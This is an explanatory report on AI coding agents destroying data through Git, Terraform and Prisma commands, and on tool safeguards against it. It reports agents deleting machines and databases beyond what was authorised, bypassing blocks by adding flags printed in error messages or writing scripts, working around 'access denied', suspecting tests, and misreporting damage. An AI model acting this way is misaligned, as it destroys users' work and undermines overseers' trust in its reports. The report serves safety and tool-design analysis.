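A model can also leave the user's files intact because it fails to do its task. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports a second score for runs in which the model both preserved the user's data and completed its task correctly. GPT-5.5 and Sol each scored 0.44, and the smaller models Terra and Luna scored 0.37 and 0.32. If the scores are shares of runs, Sol preserved the data but did not complete the task correctly in about four runs out of ten.

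The test in the table's last column matters more for Git. The agent works for a long time in a folder that also contains simulated user work, then has to undo only its own changes. GPT-5.3-Codex, which had scored 0.88 on the ordinary evaluation, kept the user's work in 8% of cases. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI had trained on this kind of task, kept it in 53% and undid its own changes perfectly in 18%. Undoing is hard because Git records who made a commit but not who made an uncommitted edit. If the user has changed line 10 of `report.py` and the agent has changed line 40, `git checkout -- report.py` removes both changes. The agent has to identify its own lines from its record of the session, then reverse them by hand.

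### Unrequested deletion in the 2026 models

The GPT-5.6 card also covers ordinary work inside OpenAI. The company had the new model, Sol, continue past coding sessions from a fixed point while another model imitated the results of its commands, so nothing real could break. A monitoring model then graded each continuation from 0 to 4. Grade 3 means misbehavior that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples include deleting data from cloud storage without approval. Sol rarely reached grade 3, but did so more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI attributes the problem to an eagerness to finish and a habit of treating whatever the user has not clearly forbidden as allowed.

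In one case from real internal use, a user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. When Sol could not find those names where it looked, it picked machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the processes running on them and force-removed worktrees. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 may have been lost, and it stopped after the user objected. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* covers this case alongside the July reports of deleted files.

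`git worktree remove` would have refused to delete a folder with uncommitted changes, but the force flag overrode that check. The check also doesn't verify that the command is running on the right machine. The user had agreed to clear three named machines, and none of the commands compared the machines Sol was clearing with that list.

OpenAI tests how well a monitor can spot misbehavior by reading a model's written reasoning. The monitor became much better at spotting destructive actions with Sol, because Sol described planned deletions and reversions more explicitly. OpenAI cautions that this does not mean Sol deleted more. The result suggests that some deletions follow from a written plan, which another program could read in time to stop them.

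GPT-6 Astra did better than Sol when OpenAI repeated the simulation with 54,218 past tasks. The monitor gave Astra 34 flags at grade 3 or above (0.063% of tasks) and Sol 73. These flags also cover other misconduct, such as using passwords without permission, and none of the four examples that OpenAI printed is a deletion. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of sessions, against 2.8% for Sol, and this suspicion could make Astra look more careful than it is. But when OpenAI left out every session in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol.

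In separate tests in simulated workplace programs, such as email and project management, Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of cases and Astra in none. When the models also received OpenAI's written policy on when to ask the user, Sol's rate was zero too. These tests contained no Git repositories. The card's safety and alignment chapters do not include the older evaluation with conflicting edits, so that evaluation's scores end at GPT-5.6.

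The improvement did not carry over to the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Citing a Wall Street Journal report, Pearl (2026) writes in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that OpenAI dropped the release planned for October because the model had become worse at honesty and at asking for authorization, and would push ahead with a task without the user's permission. OpenAI went on to GPT-6.2 Astra, described in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November.

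### Training the caller or changing the tool

A trained model can judge things that Git cannot, such as whether the user still needs an edit, and it can do so for homemade scripts as well as standard commands. But training only changes how often mistakes happen. *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex Is Also Good at Coding*, on the forum LessWrong, welcomed GPT-5.3-Codex's rise to 88% but pointed to the remaining 12%, and observed that in practice a small handful of commands matter. The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 also shows that users who rely on one model's caution may lose it with an update.

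Caution can also interrupt work. OpenAI tells developers that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result, so it may stop where the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. OpenAI already tests whether models ask for confirmation to avoid work they could do. A model therefore has to learn to ask before it discards someone's edits but not before every reset, even though the two commands may look identical.

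Making `git reset --hard` refuse to run when there are uncommitted changes, as `git worktree remove` already does, would break the many scripts that rely on the present behavior. It would also protect data only if the caller accepted the refusal. In one of the tests for the GPT-6 Astra card, models ran into restrictions such as an "access denied" error during office tasks. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for a way around the restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of those situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off its other safeguards. Still, Git's refusals are weaker barriers than "access denied", because some callers are meant to override them and Git prints the flag for doing so.

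Saving the work first avoids both problems, as disk snapshots do for `rm`. `git stash create` records uncommitted changes to tracked files as a commit without changing the working tree. An agent program could run it before every `checkout`, `restore` or `reset` and save the commit ID so that the user can recover the changes. This would add almost no overhead. The command leaves out untracked files, which `git clean` and `git worktree remove --force` delete, so those need a separate copy. Claude Code's check of `git status` before a hard reset, described in the section on permission prompts, also relies on Git's ability to list what would be lost.

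A saved copy of this kind would have survived the removal of Sol's worktrees, because a worktree's commits are stored in the main repository. Deleting the whole machine, as the user had ordered for the other three, would have destroyed it. To survive that, the work has to be on another computer, which in Git means committing and pushing it before the agent starts.

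## terraform destroy: the DataTalks.Club deletion

HashiCorp's Terraform is a tool for managing rented computing infrastructure. An engineer writes text files listing the servers, networks and databases that should exist, and Terraform creates them at a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Google. The command `terraform destroy` can delete everything Terraform manages. On 26 February 2026 an AI agent ran this command, with the owner's agreement, against the live database of DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free online courses.

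### Configuration, state and plan

An engineer writes Terraform's configuration in text files. Terraform keeps a second record, the state file, which links each entry in the configuration to a real object at the provider. If the configuration has an entry called `course_db`, the state file holds the ID of the actual database. By default, Terraform saves this record as `terraform.tfstate` on the user's own computer, according to HashiCorp. HashiCorp's *Remote State* explains that teams can instead use remote state, where Terraform writes the record to shared storage, such as Amazon's S3, so that everyone works from the same copy.

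`terraform plan` works out what has to change. Terraform looks up the current condition of the objects in the state, compares the state with the configuration, and proposes a list of actions, according to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*. The rules for that list are in HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*:

- If an entry in the configuration has no object in the state, Terraform creates one.
- If an object in the state has no entry in the configuration, Terraform destroys it.
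- If both exist but their settings differ, Terraform changes the object, or destroys and recreates it where the provider does not allow the change.

`terraform apply` carries out the list. `terraform destroy` deletes every object in the state and leaves alone anything that the state does not contain.

`terraform destroy` does not name what it will delete, unlike the dangerous `rm` commands discussed earlier, which all included a target, even if a variable sometimes hid it. The same command, run in the same folder, can delete a test server or a whole company's systems, depending on the state file there. A program that checks the text of commands can block `terraform destroy` altogether, but it cannot distinguish a harmless run from a disastrous one.

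### What Terraform does before it deletes

The project in HashiCorp's tutorial *Destroy infrastructure* has one server and one network. Terraform lists both with their settings, marks each line with a minus sign, and prints the summary "Plan: 0 to add, 0 to change, 2 to destroy." It then prompts the user to confirm destroying all resources, warns that there is no undo, and accepts only the full word `yes`. This prompt is more useful than `rm`'s because Terraform has already determined exactly what it will delete.

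The `-auto-approve` flag makes Terraform apply changes, including deletions, without asking for confirmation, according to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*. It also works with `terraform destroy`, which HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* describes as another name for `terraform apply -destroy`. The `-input=false` flag also turns off the confirmation prompt, but Terraform then treats the changes as rejected and stops with an error.

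An engineer can also separate the approval from the run. `terraform plan -out=tfplan` saves the plan in a file, and `terraform apply tfplan` makes only the changes in that file. The apply command shows no confirmation prompt, because passing the file serves as approval. `terraform destroy` does not accept a plan file, but `terraform plan -destroy -out=tfplan` saves a deletion plan that `terraform apply` can run.

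Terraform also refuses a saved plan if the state has changed since. A reply to kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* on HashiCorp's forum explains how it checks. Each state has a lineage, which Terraform chooses when it starts a new state and then keeps, and a serial number, which rises with every new version. The plan file stores both. If an engineer saves a plan at serial 41 and a colleague then applies a change that raises the serial to 42, Terraform refuses the plan as stale. If somebody has put a different state file in place, the lineage doesn't match, and Terraform refuses the plan with a different error.

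This is the standard example of plan-bound approval, which database tools have also tried, as the next section describes. The approval covers one list of changes to one recorded set of objects, but not the contents of those objects. If a thousand students hand in homework after the engineer saves a plan to delete their database, the serial stays the same and the plan remains valid.

Two further protections don't depend on anyone answering a question:

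- `prevent_destroy` is a line that the engineer adds to a resource's entry in the configuration. Terraform then rejects any plan that would destroy the resource, and `terraform destroy` cannot run at all. The line isn't part of the state, so a user who deletes the whole entry also deletes its protection, and the next `apply` destroys the resource.
- Deletion protection is a setting at the cloud provider. With it on, AWS refuses to delete a database whoever asks, as announced in AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018). AWS turned it on by default for databases that people create on its website with the "production" option. Databases that Terraform creates don't go through that website.

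### The night of 26 February

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club and teaches Terraform in its courses. This account comes from his *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published within about a week of the deletion, and Rootly's later interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

Grigorev wanted to move the website of a new project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS, where the course platform already ran. He decided to put both in one Terraform project so they could share a private network, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code advised keeping them separate, but he overruled it.

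Grigorev had also just changed computers. He thought the Terraform state was in S3, but it was on the old machine. At about 10 p.m. the agent ran `terraform plan` on the new laptop, which had the configuration but an empty state, so Terraform proposed to create everything again. Grigorev expected five or six new resources and saw about a hundred. He had turned off Claude Code's permission prompts, so the agent was already running `terraform apply` while he was still taking in the number. He stopped it, but Terraform had created some duplicate resources by then.

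He told the agent to use AWS's command-line tool to delete only the duplicates, to leave production alone, and to show him the list first. Meanwhile, he archived the Terraform folder on the old computer, including the state file, and copied the archive to the new computer so the agent could compare the two sets of resources. He mistakenly thought the clean-up had finished.

The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, which replaced the new state file with the production one. Grigorev did not notice. Some duplicate resources had been hard to delete, and the agent said it would run `terraform destroy` instead, reasoning that Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev found this logical and let it go ahead.

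| Moment | What the state file listed | What `terraform destroy` would have deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first `apply` | nothing | nothing |
| After he stopped the `apply` | the duplicates | the duplicates |
| After the agent unpacked the archive | the production platform | the production platform |

Neither account gives the full command. In his post's timeline, Grigorev calls it a "Terraform auto-approve command", so it was probably `terraform destroy -auto-approve`. With that flag, Terraform still prints its plan but does not wait for confirmation, so the list of production resources would have appeared on the screen just before the first deletions.

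By about 11 p.m. the database, private network, servers and load balancers were gone. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and scores. Grigorev was calm at first, because AWS made a backup every night at 2 a.m. Then he found that the backups were gone too. AWS's *Introduction to backups* explains that AWS deletes automated backups along with the database unless the owner chooses to keep them. Manual snapshots survive, as does a final snapshot if the owner asks for one. AWS support told him that the request was to delete everything.

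To get quick technical help, he had to buy a higher support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. AWS staff found a snapshot that was not visible in his account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows.

Grigorev was lucky that AWS could recover his data. In the Hacker News thread *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026), a former AWS employee wrote that the company could almost never recover data a customer had deleted, and that this was deliberate, because customers want deleted data to be gone. The commenter guessed that support staff had only found a final snapshot, but that fits poorly with Grigorev's account, since he should have been able to see a final snapshot from the start.

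### Did anyone ask him?

Several retellings omit the developer's consent. Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, says that a setup mistake on the new laptop confused the automation, which then erased the production system. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes the agent reading the state file and issuing the destroy command as the logical next step. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, a machine-written entry in an AI incident database, says only that the assistant executed destructive commands. Readers of any of the three could easily conclude that the agent never consulted him.

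As far as the accounts show, no program on his computer prompted him for confirmation. The permission prompts were off, and the assume-yes flag would have skipped Terraform's own confirmation prompt. But the agent told him plainly what it was about to do and why, and he agreed. His two accounts differ slightly on how this happened. In the post, the agent announces the command and he doesn't stop it. In the Rootly interview, it asks "how about I just run terraform destroy?" and he recalls thinking "Let's nuke it."

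Nolan's explanation also gets the cause backwards. The missing state file led to the duplicates, but the deletion happened because Grigorev later transferred the archive containing that file from his old computer. If he had left it there, `terraform destroy` would have removed only the duplicates.

The case is hard to reconcile with the idea that a person's hesitation protects data. Grigorev was present, he knew the tool well enough to teach it, and an hour earlier he had caught a bad plan by its size. The second time, he was wrong about what the folder contained, so he didn't hesitate. He says that if he had been working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state there and then run `destroy`, because he knows exactly what that does. The agent unpacked the state while his attention was elsewhere, and he judged the `destroy` command as though that had not happened.

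By working through an agent, Grigorev lost both the pause before the command and the knowledge of earlier steps that a person gets from typing them. He had to work out what those steps had done from the agent's output, and he was partly busy with another computer.

A permission prompt would have held back the first `apply` while he thought about the hundred resources, so there would have been no duplicates to clean up. Another might have made him look at the command that unpacked the archive. But a prompt for `terraform destroy` would only have shown him what he had just accepted.

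### Which protection would have worked

Many commenters in dsr12's thread blame the skipped review. One of them, grizmaldi, argues that the two steps exist so that the plan can be confirmed before the apply, whether a person or a bot types the commands. This is plainly right about the first `apply`, but it's less certain that reading the plan would have caught the `destroy`. The duplicates came from the same configuration as the originals, so both sets would have had the same names in Terraform's list, and mainly the IDs and other details assigned by AWS would have told them apart. The length of the list was the better clue. Grigorev had interrupted the creation of the duplicates and the agent had since deleted some, so he should have expected a short list, but Terraform would have listed the whole platform. The section on permission prompts covers how well people notice such things when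 they approve one command after another.

Whether a saved plan would have helped depends on when it was made. If the agent had saved a destroy plan before it unpacked the archive, the plan would have carried the lineage of the new laptop's state, and Terraform would have refused to apply it to the production state, even if everyone involved was convinced it was safe. But the agent proposed `destroy` after the swap. A plan saved at that point would have matched the production state, and Terraform would have applied it without asking for confirmation. Grigorev could still have read a fixed list of changes first, knowing that Terraform would run only those.

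Terraform also can't detect who passes it the plan file, so an agent that runs both `plan` and `apply` approves its own proposal. For hosted runs, HashiCorp requires a separate confirmation of saved plans, even in projects that otherwise apply changes automatically. On a laptop, the agent program would have to ask for that confirmation by showing the user the contents of the plan instead of the command that applies it.

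With `prevent_destroy` on the database, the command would have stopped with an error before deleting anything. That protection works even if everyone involved is mistaken. But it would also have blocked the harmless deletion, because the duplicate database had the same entry in the configuration. Grigorev expected to delete a duplicate, so he might well have taken the error for a nuisance and let the agent remove the `prevent_destroy` line.

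AWS deletion protection would probably have saved the data. Terraform might still have deleted the servers and taken the site offline, but AWS would have refused to delete the database until somebody turned the protection off in a separate step. Grigorev points out that an agent with his credentials could turn it off, though this would not happen as a side effect of a clean-up.

Separate projects would have prevented the whole sequence, and Claude Code had recommended them. A new project is supposed to start with an empty state, and its first plan would have listed only the new website's resources. There would have been no duplicates and no reason to put the course platform's state file in the folder. Remote state would also have prevented the first error, because Terraform on the new laptop would have read the real state from S3.

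### Whose job it is to prevent this

Grigorev calls the incident his own fault. He had delegated `plan`, `apply` and `destroy` to the agent, and he had relied on backups without ever testing that he could restore them. Since the deletion, agents may still make proposals, but he reads every plan and runs all Terraform commands himself. He turned on `prevent_destroy` and deletion protection, moved the state to S3, and gave the new website its own project. An automated job now restores the newest backup into a fresh database every night and runs a query to check that it works. Further backup copies go to S3, outside Terraform's control.

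By the time of the interview, he put more weight on what an agent can reach than on which commands it may run. He mentions a user who had blocked `rm -rf`, but Codex wrote a Python script that deleted the files anyway. He thinks an agent should have no access to a production database, though he doesn't fully follow this himself. He says separate AWS accounts and an approval pipeline would make sense for a larger team, but a person working alone would only be approving his own requests.

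Some commenters in the thread are harsher than Grigorev. One, fny, says his approval of `terraform destroy` clearly shows that he did not understand the command. Another, dragonwriter, thinks the greatest danger is that agents act just as readily where their supervisor isn't qualified to supervise. Neither point describes this case well, because Grigorev knew what the command does. A third commenter, gneray, doubts that anyone checks an agent's every action as closely as their own, and someone insists in reply that it can be done by working in small steps with very specific instructions about deletion.

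*Thinking of using AI with Terraform?* (Agunbiade, 2026) focuses on the setup rather than the person. Agunbiade, an engineer at Gruntwork, which sells a system for running Terraform, concludes that an agent may write the configuration but should not control its execution. Agunbiade recommends having an automated pipeline run `terraform plan` with read-only credentials. Colleagues read the output next to the proposed change, and the pipeline applies the change only after they accept it. Destroying something requires a code change, which somebody has to review.

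Gruntwork has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument addresses the fault that this deletion exposed. In such a pipeline, the state is kept out of folders where an agent could overwrite it while tidying up, and the agent has no credentials that can delete a database. A reviewer can still approve a wrong plan, but the reviewer sees the list before approving it, whereas Grigorev approved a command by name without seeing one.

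Terraform's confirmation prompt is a weaker barrier than it looks because an agent can answer it, as the former AWS employee pointed out in the thread. For someone in Grigorev's position, with one AWS account and nobody else to review a plan, the most important protections are deletion protection on the database and a backup that isn't deleted with it, because both still work after a mistaken `yes`.

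## DROP TABLE and forced resets: what Prisma changed and then removed

Terraform prints a list of what it will delete, even when nobody has to approve the deletion. An agent that connects directly to a database gets no such list. Databases such as PostgreSQL and MySQL keep their data in tables, which programs read and change by sending SQL statements. `DROP TABLE orders;` removes the table `orders` and everything in it. `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 7;` removes one row, and without the `WHERE` part it removes every row. Both databases run all of these statements without a confirmation prompt.

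Some of the small tools that come with the databases do ask for confirmation. `mysqladmin drop shop` prompts before deleting a whole MySQL database, and `-f` turns the prompt off. PostgreSQL's `dropdb shop` prompts only if the user adds `-i`. Its `-f` flag instead disconnects anyone still using the database so that the deletion can go ahead.

### Transactions and safe updates

SQL's own protection is the transaction, a group of statements that take effect together or not at all. `BEGIN` opens a transaction, `COMMIT` makes its changes permanent, and `ROLLBACK` cancels them:

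```
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM orders;      -- PostgreSQL prints: DELETE 48210
ROLLBACK;                -- all 48,210 rows are back
```

Someone who meant to delete one row sees the number and cancels. Without `BEGIN`, both databases by default make each statement permanent as soon as it finishes. They also differ in what a transaction covers:

| Statement after `BEGIN` | PostgreSQL | MySQL |
|---|---|---|
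| `DELETE FROM orders` | `ROLLBACK` restores the rows | `ROLLBACK` restores the rows |
| `DROP TABLE orders` | `ROLLBACK` restores the table | permanent at once |
| `DROP DATABASE shop` | refuses to run inside a transaction | permanent at once |

MySQL commits the open transaction before it drops a table. If a user deletes rows from one table and then drops another, `ROLLBACK` can't restore the deleted rows or the dropped table.

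Transactions suit a person who keeps a session open and reads each result, but agents often send SQL as single commands, such as `psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c "DELETE FROM orders"`, where `psql` is PostgreSQL's command-line client. The deletion is permanent before the agent reads the row count. An agent could first do a dry run by sending the same statement between `BEGIN` and `ROLLBACK`, but neither database requires this.

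The MySQL client's `--safe-updates` option, also available as `--i-am-a-dummy`, makes MySQL reject a `DELETE` or `UPDATE` that has neither a `WHERE` condition on an indexed column nor a `LIMIT` on the number of rows. This protects users who press Enter before typing the `WHERE` clause. It doesn't cover `DROP TABLE`, and a caller can satisfy it with `LIMIT 1000000`. It also applies only to the client's own session, so a script that connects through a programming library isn't protected unless it turns on the same setting.

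### Commands that rebuild a whole database

Many developers change their database tables through a schema tool instead of writing SQL by hand. A schema defines a database's tables and columns. Prisma, a library that connects TypeScript programs to databases, keeps the schema in a file next to the code, and its command-line tool changes the database to match. Drizzle, a competing library, has a similar tool called `drizzle-kit`. A migration is a file of SQL statements that records one change to the schema, and running all the migrations in order builds the database from nothing.

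Developers use three commands to get a development database quickly into shape:

| Command | Effect on the data | Flag that skips the question |
|---|---|---|
| `prisma migrate reset` | deletes everything and rebuilds the tables | `--force` |
| `prisma db push` | deletes whatever no longer fits the schema file | `--accept-data-loss` |
| `drizzle-kit push` | the same, for Drizzle | `--force` |

According to Prisma's *reset*, `prisma migrate reset` drops the database, creates a new one with the same name, applies all migrations and runs the project's seed scripts, which fill in starting data. The page says the command is for development environments only. But the command as typed doesn't include the database's address. Prisma reads the connection string, which contains the address, user name and password, from its settings, often a `.env` file in the project folder. The same command can therefore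 erase a test database or a live one.

Prisma's `--accept-data-loss` flag was called `--force` until version 2.17.0, according to release notes reproduced by Safety, a service that tracks software packages. The new name at least describes the consequence, which may make a person hesitate before typing it.

### An error message that includes the flag

In a non-interactive run, these tools can't prompt for confirmation, so they stop with an error. Will Madden, the lead developer of Prisma 8, quotes two of the messages. One is "Use --force to run this command without user interaction." The other gives `--accept-data-loss` as the way to ignore the data-loss warnings. Madden argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026) that an agent is trying to get a successful exit code, so it follows the instructions in the error message.

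Madden's example is a bug report filed against Claude Code, in which a request for one new schema field ended with 87 dropped tables. The account is short and names neither the tool nor the flag, but the mechanism it describes works like this:

1. A user asks for a new field in the schema.
2. The agent runs a command to update the database. The tool compares the database with the schema file and finds that matching them would destroy data.
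3. Nobody can answer a confirmation prompt, so the tool stops. Its error message includes the flag that would let it continue.
4. The agent runs the command again with the flag.
5. The `.env` file contains the address of the production database, and the tool drops 87 tables there.

Adding one field can't require deleting 87 tables. Most likely, the schema file didn't describe those tables. A synchronizing command tries to delete any table missing from the file. This surprises human developers too. In the forum thread *drizzle-kit push tells me it found data-loss statements*, a developer asks other users why Drizzle is asking for permission to delete tables. The confirmation prompt worked there because it interrupted someone who knew which tables should exist.

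The tool in step 3 failed closed, and its message included a remedy, as is usually advised. But that remedy removes the protection completely. The `--accept-data-loss` flag covers every loss the comparison finds, whether that is one column or 87 tables, and a caller can add it before anyone has seen the list. The Antigravity wrapper script mentioned in the first section does this by adding the flag to every Prisma command.

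### The Replit deletion of July 2025

The best-known database deletion by an agent came a few weeks before Prisma added its first check for AI agents. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app on the coding platform Replit. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes.

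*Replit*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, describes the agent's commands only as unauthorized and destructive, so it is unclear whether a schema tool was involved. According to the entry, the agent also wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible, which delayed recovery. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also reverts database changes. An agent's report on the damage can therefore be as unreliable as its judgment about the command. Replit now documents separate development and production databases, so work on the development copy no longer has to touch live data.

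### Two warnings: no more offers to reset, and a consent variable

When a database no longer matched its recorded migrations, which Prisma calls drift, older versions of Prisma's tool displayed a message that the database needed to be reset and all data would be lost, then asked for confirmation. Madden says people, and later their agents, deleted their databases this way because the reset was the next step in a process they trusted.

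Version 6.5 stopped offering the reset, which removed a prompt that a single `y` could confirm but left the command in place and easy to find. Mintlify's *prisma migrate*, a copy of Prisma's documentation, contains a message with no prompt that still ends by suggesting `prisma migrate reset`. Prisma's troubleshooting guide for version 7 says that solving problems in development often involves resetting the database. Having to type a separate command gives a person a useful pause, but an agent that has just read either text can take the reset as its next step.

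The second change, in version 6.15 of August 2025, was meant to detect when an AI agent was running the tool. Prisma (2025) announced that it could recognize Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Cursor, Aider and Replit. If one of them runs `prisma migrate reset --force`, Prisma blocks the command and prints instructions for the model. According to the *reset* page, the agent has to explain what it is trying to do, warn that the command irreversibly destroys all data, establish whether the database is for development or production, and ask the user for consent. It then sets the environment variable `PRISMA_USER_CONSENT_FOR_DANGEROUS_AI_ACTION` (a named value that a program receives when it starts) and runs the command again.

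This is better than a bare flag, because a model that follows the instructions will actually ask a person. But Prisma can check only that the variable is set, and the agent is the one that sets it. A later section covers such caller-set confirmations in general. A model trying to finish its task can set the variable as easily as it can add `--force`, and the message that blocks the command again includes instructions for unblocking it.

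An agent can also ask for confirmation honestly but be mistaken about what the command will affect. It has to say whether the database is for development or production, and in the 87-table case the settings pointed to production without anyone having noticed. A user who is told "this will reset your development database" has no reason to object. Grigorev's agreement to `terraform destroy` failed as a safeguard for the same reason.

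### Which agents Prisma recognizes

Prisma treats an agent it doesn't recognize as an ordinary script, so `--force` works as before. According to Prisma's July 2026 release notes, version 7.9.0 added detection of GitHub Copilot CLI, OpenCode, Cline, Goose, Amp, Crush, Augment Code, Antigravity and Devin, and extended Codex detection from macOS to Linux. The notes also list Qwen Code and Replit as additions, although Prisma had named both eleven months earlier. Either the first detection missed them in some setups or it had stopped working.

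Version 7.9.0 also checks for the generic markers `AI_AGENT` and `AGENT`, to recognize future agents whose makers adopt them. If detection depends on variables the agent sets, as these names suggest, it can fail even with a known agent. For example, a command that the agent starts inside a container doesn't normally inherit variables set outside it.

The release also extended the consent check to `db push --accept-data-loss`. The check had previously covered only `db push --force-reset`, which empties the database first. For nearly a year, a recognized agent could therefore still drop tables by using the flag that the error message recommended. Prisma (2026) said that agents could no longer opt into data loss without a user's explicit consent, but the check cannot guarantee this because the agent itself sets the consent variable.

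The other gap was in Prisma's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to offer a model ready-made tools. The server offered agents a tool called `migrate-reset` while Prisma was blocking resets on the command line. Prisma removed the tool, reasoning that an agent that needs a reset should go through the command line, where the consent check applies.

### A reset that needed no force flag

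On 28 July 2026, less than two weeks after Prisma announced the wider check, an agent emptied a production database with `prisma migrate diff`, a command the check didn't cover. The command compares two versions of a schema and reports the differences.

To find out what a series of migrations produces, Prisma runs all of them in a second, temporary database called the shadow database. Prisma usually creates and deletes this database itself, but some hosting services don't allow that, so the developer has to supply a connection string for one. In that case, Prisma empties the database at the start of each run without asking for confirmation, because it normally contains nothing worth keeping. If the developer supplies the production connection string by mistake, Prisma erases the live data.

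The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records that Claude Opus 5 wiped the database of a developer's personal project on Supabase, a database hosting service, while repairing its schema. Antipov (2026) gives the details in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, a Russian report on the case. The developer had connected Claude Code directly to the live database and let it run commands on its own. The agent passed the production address as `--shadow-database-url`, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from an outdated folder of migrations. The project lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, the settings for 21 comparison pages, and its users and their reviews. The tables `BlogPost` and `ApiKey` did not come back, even empty, because the old migrations didn't contain them.

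The agent stopped, checked and reported the loss, and the developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources. The incident involved no `--force`, `-y` or consent variable, so none of the protections Prisma had built around them applied.

The software company Wisp had described the same error two weeks earlier in *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, a first-hand account that is valuable because the company had the agent's session log. Claude Code was working in a temporary Git worktree where someone had left a `.env` file with owner-level production credentials. It ran `prisma migrate diff` and supplied the production connection string for both the database to compare and the shadow database.

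Just before the command, the model wrote that it would do read-only checks, with no edits or writes. Afterwards it reported that production was completely healthy. According to the log, the command ran at 14:32:39. At 14:33:51, the first user logged in to an empty product and received a new account.

Wisp worked out what had happened from the database itself. PostgreSQL's statistics showed almost no deleted rows, the table that lists applied migrations was gone, and the business tables were marked as new and never analyzed. A mass `DELETE` would have left the old tables in place with a high count of deleted rows. A part of the database that Prisma did not manage was intact. This pointed to a Prisma command, so the investigators searched nearly 2,000 session files for dangerous ones. Their search terms included `db push`, `migrate reset` and `--accept-data-loss`, but not `migrate diff`. They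 found the right file only because it also contained one of the terms they had searched for. A filter built from the same list would not have blocked the `migrate diff` command.

People also make this mistake without an agent. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a post on the hosting company Railway's support forum, azarapersi reports running `migrate diff` by hand with the production address in the wrong place and losing a live business's database, which had 66 applied migrations and no backup. Railway replied that it could not restore the data. An agent's lack of hesitation adds little risk here, because the name "diff" gives people no reason to hesitate either.

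A month after the Supabase reset, Prisma (2026) added an error, P3025, that stops version 7 when the shadow address is the same as the real database's. The company acknowledged that `migrate diff` had previously wiped the schema in this situation without reporting anything. The check compares the databases that the two addresses lead to, so Prisma has to know which one is the real database. It seems well suited to Wisp's command, which contained the same address twice, but it may help less when a caller pastes in the address of another project's live database.

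### Prisma 8 and the list of losses

Madden presented the third redesign two days after the Supabase reset. Madden argues that warnings don't work on agents and that a tool should not contain the catastrophic action. Prisma 8 has no reset command. It also has no shadow database, because it calculates a migration by comparing two versions of the schema file, now called the contract, without connecting to any database.

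A developer who used to run `db push` now runs `db update`, which compares the live database with the contract and makes them match. It stops whenever a change would destroy data. In July, it prompted a person at a terminal to confirm the destructive changes. In a non-interactive run, it failed with an error that included a machine-readable list of the destructive operations, such as dropping a column or table. The caller could then accept them with `-y`.

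Madden calls the old flags "blank cheques" and says that `-y` accepts only the operations in the current plan, with no stronger flag available. Removing `--force-reset` was a real improvement. The limit to the current plan is weaker than it sounds, because Prisma worked out that plan in the same run. An agent that added `-y` to its first command accepted a list of operations that neither it nor its user had seen, as it would have with `--accept-data-loss`. Terraform's saved plans avoid this by settling the list before approval.

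Prisma has since changed the command. Prisma's *db update*, the command's current documentation, describes a separate question for each table or column whose data would disappear. The caller has to answer each one by name:

`npx prisma db update --no-interactive --delete Legacy --rename User.name:User.fullName`

Here `--delete Legacy` permits the loss of the data in the model (Prisma's name for a table definition) `Legacy`. `--rename` keeps the column's data under its new name, where a simple comparison would have shown one column disappearing and another appearing. Prisma's *Global flags* describes the general `-y` flag as accepting the default answers to prompts, but `-y` is not listed among the ways to answer these questions. The page on `db update` explicitly excludes `--confirm`, another general consent flag.

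Two error codes enforce the rule. A non-interactive run fails with `CLI.CONSENT_REQUIRED` if it leaves a question unanswered, and with `CLI.CONSENT_UNUSED` if it contains a `--delete` that matches no question. A wrapper script that adds the same flags to every command would therefore break after the first deletion. The consent also lapses if the database changes between a dry run and the real one in a way that puts more data at risk, so it is close to an approval tied to a specific plan.

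In the redesigned version, an agent given the 87-table request would run `db update` and get an error with 87 unanswered questions. To continue, it would have to write 87 `--delete` flags, each naming a table. A user who saw that command in a permission prompt could hardly mistake it for one that adds a field, and the model would have the full list before any table was deleted.

But the error still gives the flags to add, so the old mechanism remains in a more detailed form, and a model can copy 87 flags as easily as one. On PostgreSQL, a contract can also group tables into namespaces. If a developer removes a whole namespace from the contract, a single flag such as `--delete billing` drops every table the contract had defined in it. A table someone added by hand still needs its own flag.

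### The marker and the wrong database

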